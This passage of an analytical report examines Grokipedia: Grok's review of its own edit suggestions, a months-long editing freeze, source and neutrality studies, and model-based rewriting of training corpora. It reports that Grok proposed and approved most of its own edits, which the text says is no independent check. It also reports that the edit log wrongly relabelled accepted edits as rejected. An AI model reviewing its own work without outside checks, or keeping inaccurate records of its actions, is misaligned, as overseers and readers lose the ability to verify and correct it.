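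At first, readers had trouble tracing edits to Grokipedia. In November 2025, the American fact-checking site PolitiFact found no way to view past edits and couldn't establish whether a person or Grok fixed errors. In December, *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2 but Grok is running the show* (Hart, 2025) reported a counter showing 22,319 approved edits, but no way to find out what they were, which pages they affected or who had suggested them. xAI later added a live feed of edits and a log for each article.

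The form works best for readers who can point to one passage and write its replacement. After Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, published a blog post listing errors in the article about him, an experienced Wikipedia editor asked Grok to read the post, check it and make any necessary corrections. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) reports that Grok replied that the request contained "no specific proposed changes to the text". Yet Musk said Grok would do this kind of work for all human knowledge, reading documents, checking their claims and rewriting pages to match. Grok may well have been able to do it here, but the review process didn't require it to do so.

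### Grok as its own editor

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, collected the edits that appeared in the live feed between October 2025 and January 2026. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December, overtook those from people and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. If those rates held throughout, Grok alone proposed and approved roughly three in four of the accepted changes.

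The similar acceptance rates are mildly reassuring, since a reviewer that favoured its own suggestions would have approved more of them. In one case Grok suggested that the page on Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, should mention that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected the suggestion because it would emphasise "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance", a judgement many human editors would share.

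But Grok's review of its own suggestions isn't an independent check. The suggestions seem to draw on trending topics and daily news on X, so a false story circulating there can influence both the proposal and the review. On 31 January 2026, a day after the US government released a batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's page that the files had never mentioned Musk, although the new batch mentioned him several times. CJR doesn't report whether Grok approved the change.

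### The freeze of 2026

In the summer of 2026 Renée DiResta of Georgetown University and Ronald Robertson of Stanford noticed that some suggestions had been "in review" for more than six weeks, though the Tow Center had earlier measured a median wait of about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted an uncontroversial update saying that SpaceX had sold shares to the public on 12 June. Grok didn't respond. *Is Elon Musk's Grokipedia Dead?* (Gil, 2026) noted that on 6 August the SpaceX page still described the sale as upcoming.

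DiResta and Robertson then looked for the pages most likely to show activity. Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its articles, but its search box suggests the most-viewed titles containing whatever word a user types. They entered the 10,000 words most common in the site's titles and got a list of more than 300,000 pages. They analysed 34,519 pages that had at least one suggested edit, with a total of 225,496 suggestions, and found no decision from the previous three months. On the page about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April but none submitted after that date.

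Grok could still have been making changes on its own that didn't appear in the stalled queue. But a comparison of archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April found the main text identical in every one. The sample is small next to 6 million articles, but people tend to archive pages that matter to them, and if Grok had been updating even one such page in a hundred, the sample would almost certainly have included some.

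The shutdown seems to have come in stages. Two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had produced 57.8% of the suggestions in the sample, and they stopped submitting between March and mid-April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were pending. People had submitted about 216 a week since April, or roughly 3,200 in total, so most of the backlog probably dates from before the freeze.

DiResta and Robertson rule out a flood of spam as the cause, partly because 97% of submissions were tagged as updating information. The tag is weak evidence, since someone trying to slant an article could use it too. The approval rate is stronger evidence, since Grok had been approving or carrying out 76.5% of these suggestions until it stopped. Thirteen volunteers made 42.6% of all the suggestions from humans, and the most active had submitted over 8,000 corrections.

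The edit log was also unreliable. On 14 March 2026 Grok apparently rewrote articles across the site. The log ties each suggestion to the passage the reader highlighted. Where the rewrite had removed that passage, the system changed accepted suggestions to "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found". DiResta and Robertson discovered this by comparing the live log with the Tow Center's earlier copy. Of ten early edits to the page on the actress Prunella Scales that the Tow Center's data lists as approved, nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes.

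This was probably a software fault, not an attempt to deceive. Still, a researcher who relied on today's log would underestimate how often Grok accepted corrections, and only an outside copy revealed the mistake. The live feed had also disappeared by then. It was working on 12 January but returned an error by 5 March.

### The restart and the site now

Grok began updating articles and carrying out readers' requests again in September 2026. The Russian business site rb.ru reported that Grok had rechecked the pages on Barack Obama and Musk (Монахова, in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*). Grokipedia version 0.3 followed on 30 September. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) describes a new home page with featured and popular articles, and a restored page of live edits that shows more changes at once. The articles looked much the same.

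Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, found that in early November the site was full of overlong and often outdated articles, and he still couldn't explain why updates had stopped in the spring. Grokipedia had two pages about him, one of which credited him with another Bill Adair's 19 years in minor league baseball. The site shows readers' requests and Grok's decisions on them, but Wikipedia reveals more about its editors and every change they make.

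### How the text reaches other systems

Many people encounter Grokipedia's text without visiting the site. In January 2026 The Guardian tested GPT-5.2, then the latest model behind ChatGPT, and reported that it frequently cited Grokipedia. That same month, The Verge found that Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity also drew on it, mainly for obscure or highly specific questions. Users are least likely to notice mistakes in answers to such questions, and have the fewest other sources to check them against.

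Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking search results, counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems by March 2026, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, some 70 times as many. DiResta and Robertson, who report the count, worry that an encyclopedia that stops updating without notice will spread outdated facts through other companies' AI answers.

Programs, including those that collect text for AI companies, probably account for many of Grokipedia's page views. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits to the whole site in June 2026, while Grokipedia's own statistics showed more than 83 million views of the Obama page alone since launch, or about 9 million a month. The site may have been busier in months other than June.

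A web corpus that includes both encyclopedias will contain many passages twice, once in Wikipedia's wording and once as Grok altered it. The repetition gives a claim extra weight in pretraining even if every copy comes from the same source. A developer can exclude grokipedia.com with one line of code, but it is much harder to exclude a blog post or school essay whose author took a fact from ChatGPT, which had taken it from Grokipedia. Wikipedia's editors have told contributors not to use Grokipedia as a source, partly because Grok could otherwise cite a Wikipedia article that is based on Grok's own text.

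xAI faces the same problem. Its crawler was collecting pages for Grok 4.5 during Grokipedia's first eight months, and the company hasn't disclosed whether it skipped them.

### Open disputes against wider coverage

The usual argument for Wikipedia is that its volunteers, even if biased, have to argue in public. According to a 2026 analysis in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which DiResta and Robertson quote, Wikipedia's openness "renders bias visible and contestable through edits, disputes, and deliberation", whereas Grokipedia hides any bias inside a model's behaviour. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future*, similarly calls Grokipedia a walled garden that lacks many of Wikipedia's interactive functions. McGrady told CJR, "It's unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project." According to the same article, it is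 unclear how far Musk can influence Grok's decisions.

The freeze is stronger evidence for this argument than any single biased article. Nearly a million people edit Wikipedia each year, and if a thousand of them quit, others can do the work. When xAI's system stopped responding, Grokipedia's most dedicated contributors could do nothing. One reported that even a member of xAI's team couldn't give him a status update.

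However, bias may go uncorrected under open editing even when everyone can see it. The differences in tone that the Manhattan Institute found in Wikipedia's articles on American politicians had survived years of such editing. People who think Wikipedia's editors are hostile to them will take little comfort in being able to argue with those editors. A machine that answers in three minutes and has no reputation to defend could be an improvement for them, provided its owner doesn't make it favor one side.

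The stronger defence of Grokipedia is that AI can cover more than volunteers can. Adair would give Grok's writing a D, but he thinks it adds content and context that Wikipedia often lacks. His Wikipedia article contains no errors, but it dwells on trivial events and leaves out criticism of his work, and Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest rules prevent him from improving it. A Wikipedia page on a minor figure improves only when a volunteer takes an interest, while Grok can search for material on millions of subjects.

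Searching widely doesn't help much when the sources are bad or missing. McGrady doubts that Grok has access to books and articles that aren't online. In *Grokipedia*, Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and is now one of its best-known critics, traced several errors in version 0.1 to poor sources. He wrote that the system lacked the human judgement needed to question sources when they conflict.

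An encyclopedia could sensibly have both if an AI found missing material and proposed changes, and people debated them in public before anything was published. Adair wants Wikipedia to learn from Grokipedia in roughly this way, and DiResta and Robertson think an AI-assisted encyclopedia could work well with humans involved. This wouldn't work for Musk's larger plan. Volunteers might keep up with suggestions for the most important articles, but they could never review changes to trillions of words of training text, so Grok would have to get nearly all of those changes right by itself.

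## Is Grokipedia more accurate or more neutral than Wikipedia?

The evidence so far suggests that Grokipedia is neither more accurate nor more neutral than Wikipedia, though there is much less evidence on accuracy. Researchers have compared the two encyclopedias' wording, citations and treatment of politicians across thousands of articles. But nobody appears to have had experts check a large sample of Grokipedia's statements for truth, so the accuracy Musk claims for it has not been measured. Grokipedia does better on some subjects, and part of Musk's complaint about Wikipedia is justified.

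### Grokipedia as a sample of the plan

Grokipedia is the closest public example of a rewritten corpus, because Grok applied to Wikipedia roughly the procedure Musk wants to apply to all human knowledge. But it is an unusual example, because Grok started from popular articles that Wikipedia's volunteers had already checked, which left few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones. The same procedure might well improve a careless blog post. However, Grok can also find plenty of other sources to check popular subjects against, and it couldn't do that for much of a full corpus. A newer version of Grok might also do better than the ones that wrote these articles.

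Only part of the site is a sample of rewriting at all. Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 articles, nearly the whole of Grokipedia, in the three days after its launch. They cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens and ran every passage through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two passages with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

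cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. The 56% of articles that carried Wikipedia's licence notice had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, and the rest averaged 0.77. A score of 0.77 doesn't mean that Grok kept 77% of the wording, since two independent articles about the same town would also resemble each other. The measure can also miss a single changed word that alters how an event comes across.

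Some articles without the notice are also copied from Wikipedia. One, on an Indian power station, keeps Wikipedia's ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996".

Grok most heavily rewrote the articles that Wikipedia's editors had worked on most. In a random subset of 30,000 articles, those in Wikipedia's two highest quality classes were far more likely to lack the licence notice than the short, undeveloped ones. Grok mostly rewrote articles on politics, history, religion and people's lives, and mostly copied those on biology, technology and sport. Of 2,056 articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of the whole site.

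Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found much the same pattern with a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a page changes the odds that Grok rewrote it. The number of references was the strongest predictor of a rewrite, and recent disputes between editors also raised the odds. The researchers counted every page with the licence notice as unchanged, which is a rough test because Grok edited some of those pages too.

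This is close to the wrong order of priorities for a project meant to fix errors, since a three-sentence article with no references needs more help than one that editors have argued over for years. It makes more sense if xAI mainly wanted to answer Wikipedia on disputed subjects. A more innocent explanation is that a page with many references gives Grok more material to work with.

*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), a separate study by different authors, compared 17,790 pairs of articles drawn from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited pages. It found that 34% of the pairs were highly similar and 66% had diverged. The rewritten share is higher than on Grokipedia as a whole, as one would expect from a sample of heavily edited pages.

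### Accuracy

The day after Grokipedia launched, Musk wrote that it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy", as Tuquero reported in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia* (2025). Researchers could test Grokipedia's accuracy with methods already used on Wikipedia. In 2005, the journal Nature compared science entries in Wikipedia and the Encyclopaedia Britannica and found an average of 3.85 errors per entry in Wikipedia and 2.92 in Britannica, according to *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025).

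A later study, *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, checked articles on 100 drugs against pharmacology textbooks and found the information 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete. That leaves little room to improve accuracy, since a hundredfold reduction in errors would only lower the number of wrong statements from three in a thousand to three in a hundred thousand. The completeness figure is more interesting for Musk's plan because it shows that missing information can be counted when an outside source, here a textbook, supplies the list of what the article should contain.

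No comparable test of Grokipedia seems to exist, and the large comparisons were not designed to measure accuracy. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), the preprint of the PNAS study, lists invented claims and selective omissions among the things its measures can't detect. Hadad and colleagues also did not assess factual correctness. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from people who checked a few articles, often on subjects they already knew well.

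For PolitiFact, Tuquero looked at passages where Grokipedia's text differed from Wikipedia's. She found that some of Grokipedia's additions cited sources that didn't support them, some had no citation, and some were misleading or opinionated. She doesn't say how many she found. PolitiFact corrected her article in December 2025, withdrawing one alleged error because Grokipedia had been right about when the physics prize is presented at the Nobel ceremony. A proper test would need at least two people to grade each statement.

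Other mistakes are visible without any outside source. Chappell (2025) noticed that Grokipedia's article on Wikipedia put the number of English articles in October 2025 at more than 7 million, then further down at "over 6.8 million". Both can be true, but the second figure was out of date, since Wikipedia had passed 6.9 million in January. Grok probably combined sources from different dates without comparing them.

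In the most thorough count, Adair found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about his career in journalism, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Wikipedia's article about him has about 700 words and no errors. At Grokipedia's error rate, an article of that length would contain about four, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Only seven of the 32 errors seem to be things Grok made up, such as an award from Manhattan College, so a model that never made anything up could still have produced the other 25.

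Grok also added real details from scattered websites, which Adair thinks can bring balance to articles that need it. The longer article has more true statements and more false ones. That may be acceptable to a reader who wants background and checks anything important. It is a poor result for a procedure meant to delete errors, since Grok borrowed heavily from a page that had none. However, this is only one article, and Adair, who founded a fact-checking site, is better than most people at finding mistakes.

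Sanger gave Grokipedia version 0.1's article about him a C. Most of the errors he found were minor, such as wrong emphasis or plausible but mistaken inferences, but he considered some more serious. The article claimed that his family was only nominally religious, which he says Grok hallucinated. It also implied that his father's work studying seabirds had something to do with Sanger becoming an agnostic. A checker could confirm the father's job and the son's agnosticism separately and miss the false connection between them.

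### Sources

A statement can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. Tuquero criticised a line that Grok added about the death of the singer Feist's father, because the citation leads to a ranking of Canadian indie rock songs that Vice published in 2017, when Feist's father was still alive. But the artist Harold Feist did die in May 2021, as Siddiqui reported in *Feist On New Motherhood And New Music* (2021). Grok presumably got the fact from another source and attached the wrong link.

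A model trained on that sentence would learn a true fact, so the bad citation would do no direct harm. But a reader who checked the link would find no support for the claim, and a program that deleted every statement not supported by its cited source would delete this one. Studies of Grokipedia's sources are therefore useful mainly as evidence of how carefully Grok checks its text, and their results can't be converted into an error rate.

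Triedman and Mantzarlis first used Wikipedia editors' ratings of 880 frequently discussed sites. Sites rated generally reliable received 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while sites rated generally unreliable received 2.9% and 5.4%. Among Grokipedia articles without the licence notice, 11.7% cited at least one site that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Some of that difference comes from article length, because an article with more citations has more chances to include a blacklisted site.

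Critics of Wikipedia won't accept its list as a standard, since much of their objection is to its choice of sources. DiResta notes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Sanger has argued for treating The Epoch Times, a right-wing newspaper, as reliable. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with scores that combine ratings by several outside groups of experts, and the difference was in the same direction. Highly rated sites made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sites that the two encyclopedias cite. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for an arm of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, though he did the study independently.

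Grokipedia rarely cites the worst sources, but its use of them is hard to defend. It cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Its article on the "Clinton body count" used InfoWars' lists of deaths to argue that the official accounts deserve more scrutiny, whereas an article about a conspiracy theory might reasonably cite InfoWars to document what believers think.

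Grokipedia also cites Grok's own output. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that X users had shared. One is cited for a sentence about a scandal in the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The user had asked Grok to dig up dirt on Verhofstadt, and Grok's answer ended with a warning that some of it was speculative.

A more recent study, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026), classified sources by type instead of rating them. In September 2026, the researchers collected 1,000 pairs of articles from Wikipedia's most-revised pages, with almost 600,000 citations. They used a language model to sort each citation into one of eight categories, based on the work cited and not just the website that hosts it.

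| Kind of source | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic and scholarly | 26.7% | 9.9% |
| Government and official | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Corporate and commercial | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Encyclopedias and other reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| NGOs and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Opinion and advocacy | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| User-generated content | 1.4% | 6.6% |

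These categories don't rank sources by quality. A census table is a better source for a town's population than a journal article, so Grokipedia's larger share of government sources could be a strength. The sorting is also imperfect. When two models agreed on a category, two human coders agreed 90% of the time, but when the models disagreed, the humans agreed only 30% of the time. The big differences hold despite this, but the small one for opinion pieces is uncertain. A second comparison, based on a list of articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important, found differences in the same direction.

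The academic figures seem to contradict the earlier study, which found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. This is probably mostly because the studies counted sources differently. Wikipedia's editors often cite scholarly books without a link, or link to a copy on Google Books or the Internet Archive. A count of academic domains misses those books, but Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted them.

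Which site cites more sources also depends on the sample. Across the whole site at launch, Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia. Grok adds many references to pages that had few, but on the most-revised pages, which volunteers had already sourced heavily, Grokipedia cited fewer per 1,000 words than Wikipedia (21.8 compared with 34.0).

Grokipedia's articles also gain about 21 citations for every additional 1,000 words, almost regardless of subject, whereas Wikipedia's rate varies widely. Mehdizadeh and colleagues compare this regularity to a mechanical quota, though they can't tell whether xAI set one. If it did, Grok would be adding sources to meet the quota, which would help explain irrelevant citations like the one for Feist's father.

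This changed little over ten months of development. In 69 articles that the researchers had also collected in November 2025, citation density barely changed, and the academic share of citations rose only from 9.9% to 10.4%. The share from news fell by 3.6 percentage points, while the share from reference works rose by 2.5. The September collection also contained 269 citations to Grokipedia itself, in 29 articles, including those on Iran and Israel. A claim with such a citation may look independently confirmed when Grok has only repeated it.

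### Neutrality

An accurate, well-sourced article can still favour one side through its choice of facts and wording. Triedman and Mantzarlis give the example of Grokipedia's article on media bias in the United States, which opens with an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in major news outlets, while Wikipedia's opens with the history of partisan newspapers. They also point to Grokipedia's article on Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, which gives more prominence than Wikipedia's to criticism of his years as chief prosecutor, including an accusation that Musk has made. The researchers warn that they looked at too few articles to draw firm conclusions from such cases.

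Yasseri and Mohammadi tried to measure an article's political lean from the news outlets it cites. They scored each outlet from left to right, averaged the scores for each article and subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's. Articles that Grok had copied showed almost no difference, but the rewritten ones tended to shift to the right. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), the shift was consistent in religion, history, and literature and art.

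Even the rewritten articles relied mostly on left-leaning outlets, though less than Wikipedia's did. Musk could reasonably call that a move towards the centre. But it is weak evidence about framing in either direction, because an article may cite a left-leaning newspaper only for a neutrally reported election result.

Hadad and colleagues mapped which people and organisations appear in articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and how the text relates them to one another. These maps were largely the same for Grokipedia and Wikipedia. The introductions differed more, and on some topics they varied in how much they praised their subjects or dwelt on conflict.

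The largest direct test of neutrality, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. It used articles collected in March 2026, when Grokipedia was on version 0.2. Four language models (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok itself) rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

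On average, the judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased. All four rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. The difference was smallest in Grok's ratings, which classed 66% of Grokipedia's articles and 70% of Wikipedia's as neutral. The judges' standards varied widely, with DeepSeek rating 87% of all the articles as neutral and Claude only 25%. Excluding Claude lowers the shares of biased articles to about 24% for Grokipedia and 18% for Wikipedia, which narrows the gap from nine percentage points to about six.

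To find out whom each encyclopedia favours, Vlahos and colleagues used scores that political scientists had given to the politicians' parties on nine scales, such as economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality. For each encyclopedia they then fitted the equation

rating = α + β₁x₁ + … + β₉x₉ + judge effect + error.

Each x is the party's position on one scale, in standard deviations. Each β is how many points the rating rises when the party moves one standard deviation along that scale and its positions on the others stay the same.

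For economically right-wing parties, β was 0.22 in Grokipedia, the largest value for either encyclopedia. That is equivalent to moving 22 of every 100 articles up one step on the five-point scale. In Wikipedia, β was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Support for LGBT equality was associated with slightly more favourable articles in Wikipedia (0.08) and slightly less favourable ones in Grokipedia (−0.10). Grokipedia's articles were also more favourable to politicians whose parties respect democratic norms (0.12), a departure from neutrality that many readers would accept.

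These results support Musk's claim that Wikipedia has a slant, at least on social issues. They also suggest that Grok gave the articles a new and larger slant when it rewrote them. The estimate of how much larger depends on the judges, most of which other researchers place left of centre. A judge with that lean might rate an even-handed article about a right-wing politician as flattering. If this adds c to the economic β for both encyclopedias, the true values are −c for Wikipedia and 0.22 − c for Grokipedia. The gap is 0.22 for any c, so the finding that Grokipedia is more favourable to the economic right than Wikipedia is fairly safe. But if c were above 0.11, Grokipedia would be the more neutral of the two on this scale.

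Grok's own ratings make that only slightly less likely, because the margin was small and researchers disagree about which way Grok leans. The judges may also have learned what a neutral encyclopedia sounds like largely from Wikipedia, which most developers use as training data. The instructions also took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy. When Vlahos and colleagues removed that definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so the wording of the instructions wasn't responsible for the result. They had no human graders to compare with the models.

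Sanger got the opposite result from a smaller test. The day after Grokipedia's launch, he had ChatGPT's GPT-4o model grade the introductions of 11 pairs of articles from 1 (most neutral) to 5 (most biased). Wikipedia averaged 3.5 and Grokipedia 2.1. Grokipedia did better on eight topics and equally well on three. The choice of topics can easily explain this, because Sanger had originally picked them to illustrate Wikipedia's bias, which would favor almost any other encyclopedia. Political bias in GPT-4o can't easily explain it, since Sanger notes that people widely perceive the model as leaning left. Sanger says that the test is not a scientific study.

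One of his topics was the origin of the COVID-19 virus. GPT-4o gave Wikipedia a 3, flagging phrases such as "not supported by evidence" and "conspiracy theories", and gave Grokipedia a 1. UnHerd's *Grokipedia is another form of online disinformation* reports a similar contrast in the entries on the lab-leak theory, which Wikipedia introduces as a conspiracy theory and Grokipedia does not.

Grokipedia has the better case here. Much of the published research favours an animal origin, but nobody has established how the virus first infected people. A laboratory accident remains possible, and dismissing it as a conspiracy theory goes beyond the evidence. Still, a neutral score doesn't show that Grokipedia weighed the research correctly, because an article that treated the two explanations as equally likely could also score a 1.

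The problem is plainer with alternative medicine, where Wikipedia got a 5, its worst score, and Grokipedia got a 2. GPT-4o objected to phrases in Wikipedia such as "lack biological plausibility" and "pseudoscience". Under Sanger's instructions, a question is controversial if the public widely debates it, and an article is biased if it takes a side. By that rule, an article becomes less neutral when it correctly says that homeopathic remedies work no better than a placebo. If xAI used such a test to decide what to rewrite, Grok would remove true statements from the corpus if enough people disputed them.

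## Can a language model rewrite a whole training corpus?

A language model can rewrite text on the scale Musk proposed. Developers already use models to rewrite trillions of tokens for pretraining, and a large AI company could afford the computing. But almost all of this work is rephrasing, which is meant to keep a document's facts unchanged. No developer appears to have published a corpus in which a model searched for false statements and replaced them.

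### How rephrasing became common

Developers began rewriting web pages because they were running short of good ones. Quality filters can discard up to 99% of what a crawler collects, according to *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), and models gain less each time they are trained on the remaining pages again. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini and colleagues, January 2024) proposed having a fairly small model restate existing pages, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on an ordinary web corpus plus 85 billion tokens of rephrased pages, and it predicted unfamiliar text better than models trained on twice as much original text.

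The amount of rewritten text has grown quickly since then. NVIDIA rephrased two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Arcee AI's Trinity models, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). By comparison, Grok 4.5's whole corpus has more than 10 trillion tokens. Developers also reuse one another's rewrites. According to the technical report *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of that model's corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens came from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, which includes later versions of Nemotron-CC, along with code and mathematics.

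xAI probably does some rephrasing too. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) lists Grok with Kimi K2 and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rephrased text or benefiting from it, though it gives no amount for Grok. If xAI ever announces that Grok has rewritten its own training data, it may therefore mean only that Grok rephrased it.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on its model, provides the clearest evidence that rewording training text affects what a model knows. The company trained an early version of the model on a collection of Wikipedia text in three ways, then tested the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

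| Training text | Passes through the text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 each | 28.94% |

The model was trained on each passage about ten times in every case, so the difference comes from the wording. Most of the gain came from rephrasing the text once. The rewriter was supposed to keep the facts the same but may have added information from its own training, and the test can't separate the effect of those additions from the effect of rewording. If stating a corrected fact in ten ways makes it easier for a model to learn, the same will be true of a wrong correction. The team rephrased each of its large collections at most twice, and it calls keeping facts accurate across many subjects an unsolved problem.

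### The steps of a rewriting pipeline

Kimi K2's procedure for rephrasing text is typical, and other developers differ mainly in how they choose and check their documents.

A developer first chooses which text to rewrite. The Kimi team chose well-written passages that were rich in knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues instead used mediocre pages in REWIRE, a method they published in the same month as Musk's post. They had a model with 70 billion parameters reason about the purpose of each page before writing an improved version. They kept the best tenth of the results, and about 82% of the rewritten text in their final mixture came from pages that a filter would have discarded. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to decide whether to drop each passage, leave it unchanged or clean it.

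Next, the pipeline splits long documents, because models tend to lose material when they rewrite a long text all at once. Kimi's rewriter works through the pieces in order, with the surrounding text as context, and a program joins the results. Splitting is riskier for factual correction, because the evidence of an error may be elsewhere in the document. For instance, a rewriter that saw only one of the two article counts in Grokipedia's article on Wikipedia could not detect that they conflict.

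A prompt then specifies what the rewriter should produce. The Kimi team varies the style and perspective so that the versions differ. Niklaus and colleagues compared a dozen prompts and got the best training text by asking for tables, tutorials, lists of common questions, or mathematical problems with worked solutions. Most of the prompts for a plain restatement produced training text no better than a good collection of ordinary web pages.

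The next step is a fidelity check. The Kimi team compares the meaning of each rephrased passage with that of its source. Huang and colleagues use a stricter check when they prepare examples to train the small model that directs their pipeline. A much larger model compares the passage before and after rewriting, and rejects the rewrite if it contains invented facts or has lost information. The rewriter can then try again, up to five times. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) uses rewards to train the rewriter itself to be faithful.

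Musk's plan differs most from rephrasing in how rewrites must be checked. The check for rephrasing compares each rewrite to the original page. Suppose the page says a bridge opened in 1921, but it opened in 1922. A rewrite that keeps 1921 passes, and one that corrects the date should fail because it no longer matches the page. A rewrite that drops the date should also fail, because it loses information. To correct facts, xAI would have to replace this check with one that compares the rewrite to evidence outside the page, which is much harder to automate.

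Finally, the developer mixes the rewritten text with original text, because training on rephrased text alone usually gives disappointing results. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, a model trained only on tutorials averaged 12.32 on a set of benchmarks, while one trained on half tutorials and half web pages averaged 14.30. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* and found that models learned no faster from rephrased text alone than from ordinary web text. But when given a lot of data, models trained on a mix of one part rephrased text to two parts web text reached the same level of prediction five to ten times faster than those trained on web text alone.

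BeyondWeb reports a similar gain from a mixture with 40% synthetic text. A model trained on 23 billion tokens of the mixture matched the accuracy of one trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text. DatologyAI, which ran the study, sells data curation. It compared its mixture with a lightly filtered web corpus, so part of the gain probably comes from choosing better pages to rephrase. The mixture's advantage in training tokens over NVIDIA's rephrased text was smaller, a factor of 2.7.

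Researchers disagree about how much of a training corpus should be rephrased text. Kang and colleagues put the best share at about 30%. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60% to 80%, probably because text in the form of questions and tables resembles their exam-style benchmarks more than ordinary prose does. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the best share for general web text rose with the computing budget, from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest. For mathematics and code, it reached 100%.

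Musk said he would retrain on the rewritten corpus, which suggests that rewritten text would make up close to 100% of the training data. Mixing the originals back in is harmless when both versions contain the same facts, but it would restore any errors that Grok had corrected. xAI could avoid this and still keep most of the human wording by having Grok change only the sentences it flags as wrong.

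To rewrite a whole corpus, Grok would have to leave good text alone, which models don't do reliably without special training. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes training a model with 8 billion parameters to rewrite unsafe passages and copy safe ones exactly. At first the model copied only about one safe passage in ten without changes. After training, its copies shared about 98% of their tokens with the originals. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the remaining 2% would be 200 billion tokens, though most of these changes would presumably be harmless.

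### How much the rewriter has to know

Rephrasing takes surprisingly little knowledge. Niklaus and colleagues tried rewriters with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters and saw almost no benefit beyond 1 billion. BeyondWeb puts the point of diminishing returns at about 3 billion, and Kang and colleagues found that rewriters larger than about 8 billion didn't necessarily help.

Niklaus and colleagues also compared two small models that turned web pages into mathematical problems. One always included a solution, while the other gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. The second model's output was better for training, apparently because it was more varied. These studies show which rewrites help a model learn, but they are a poor guide to which rewriter would get the facts right, because a small model can turn a page about a medicine into a neat table without being able to check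 whether the medicine works.

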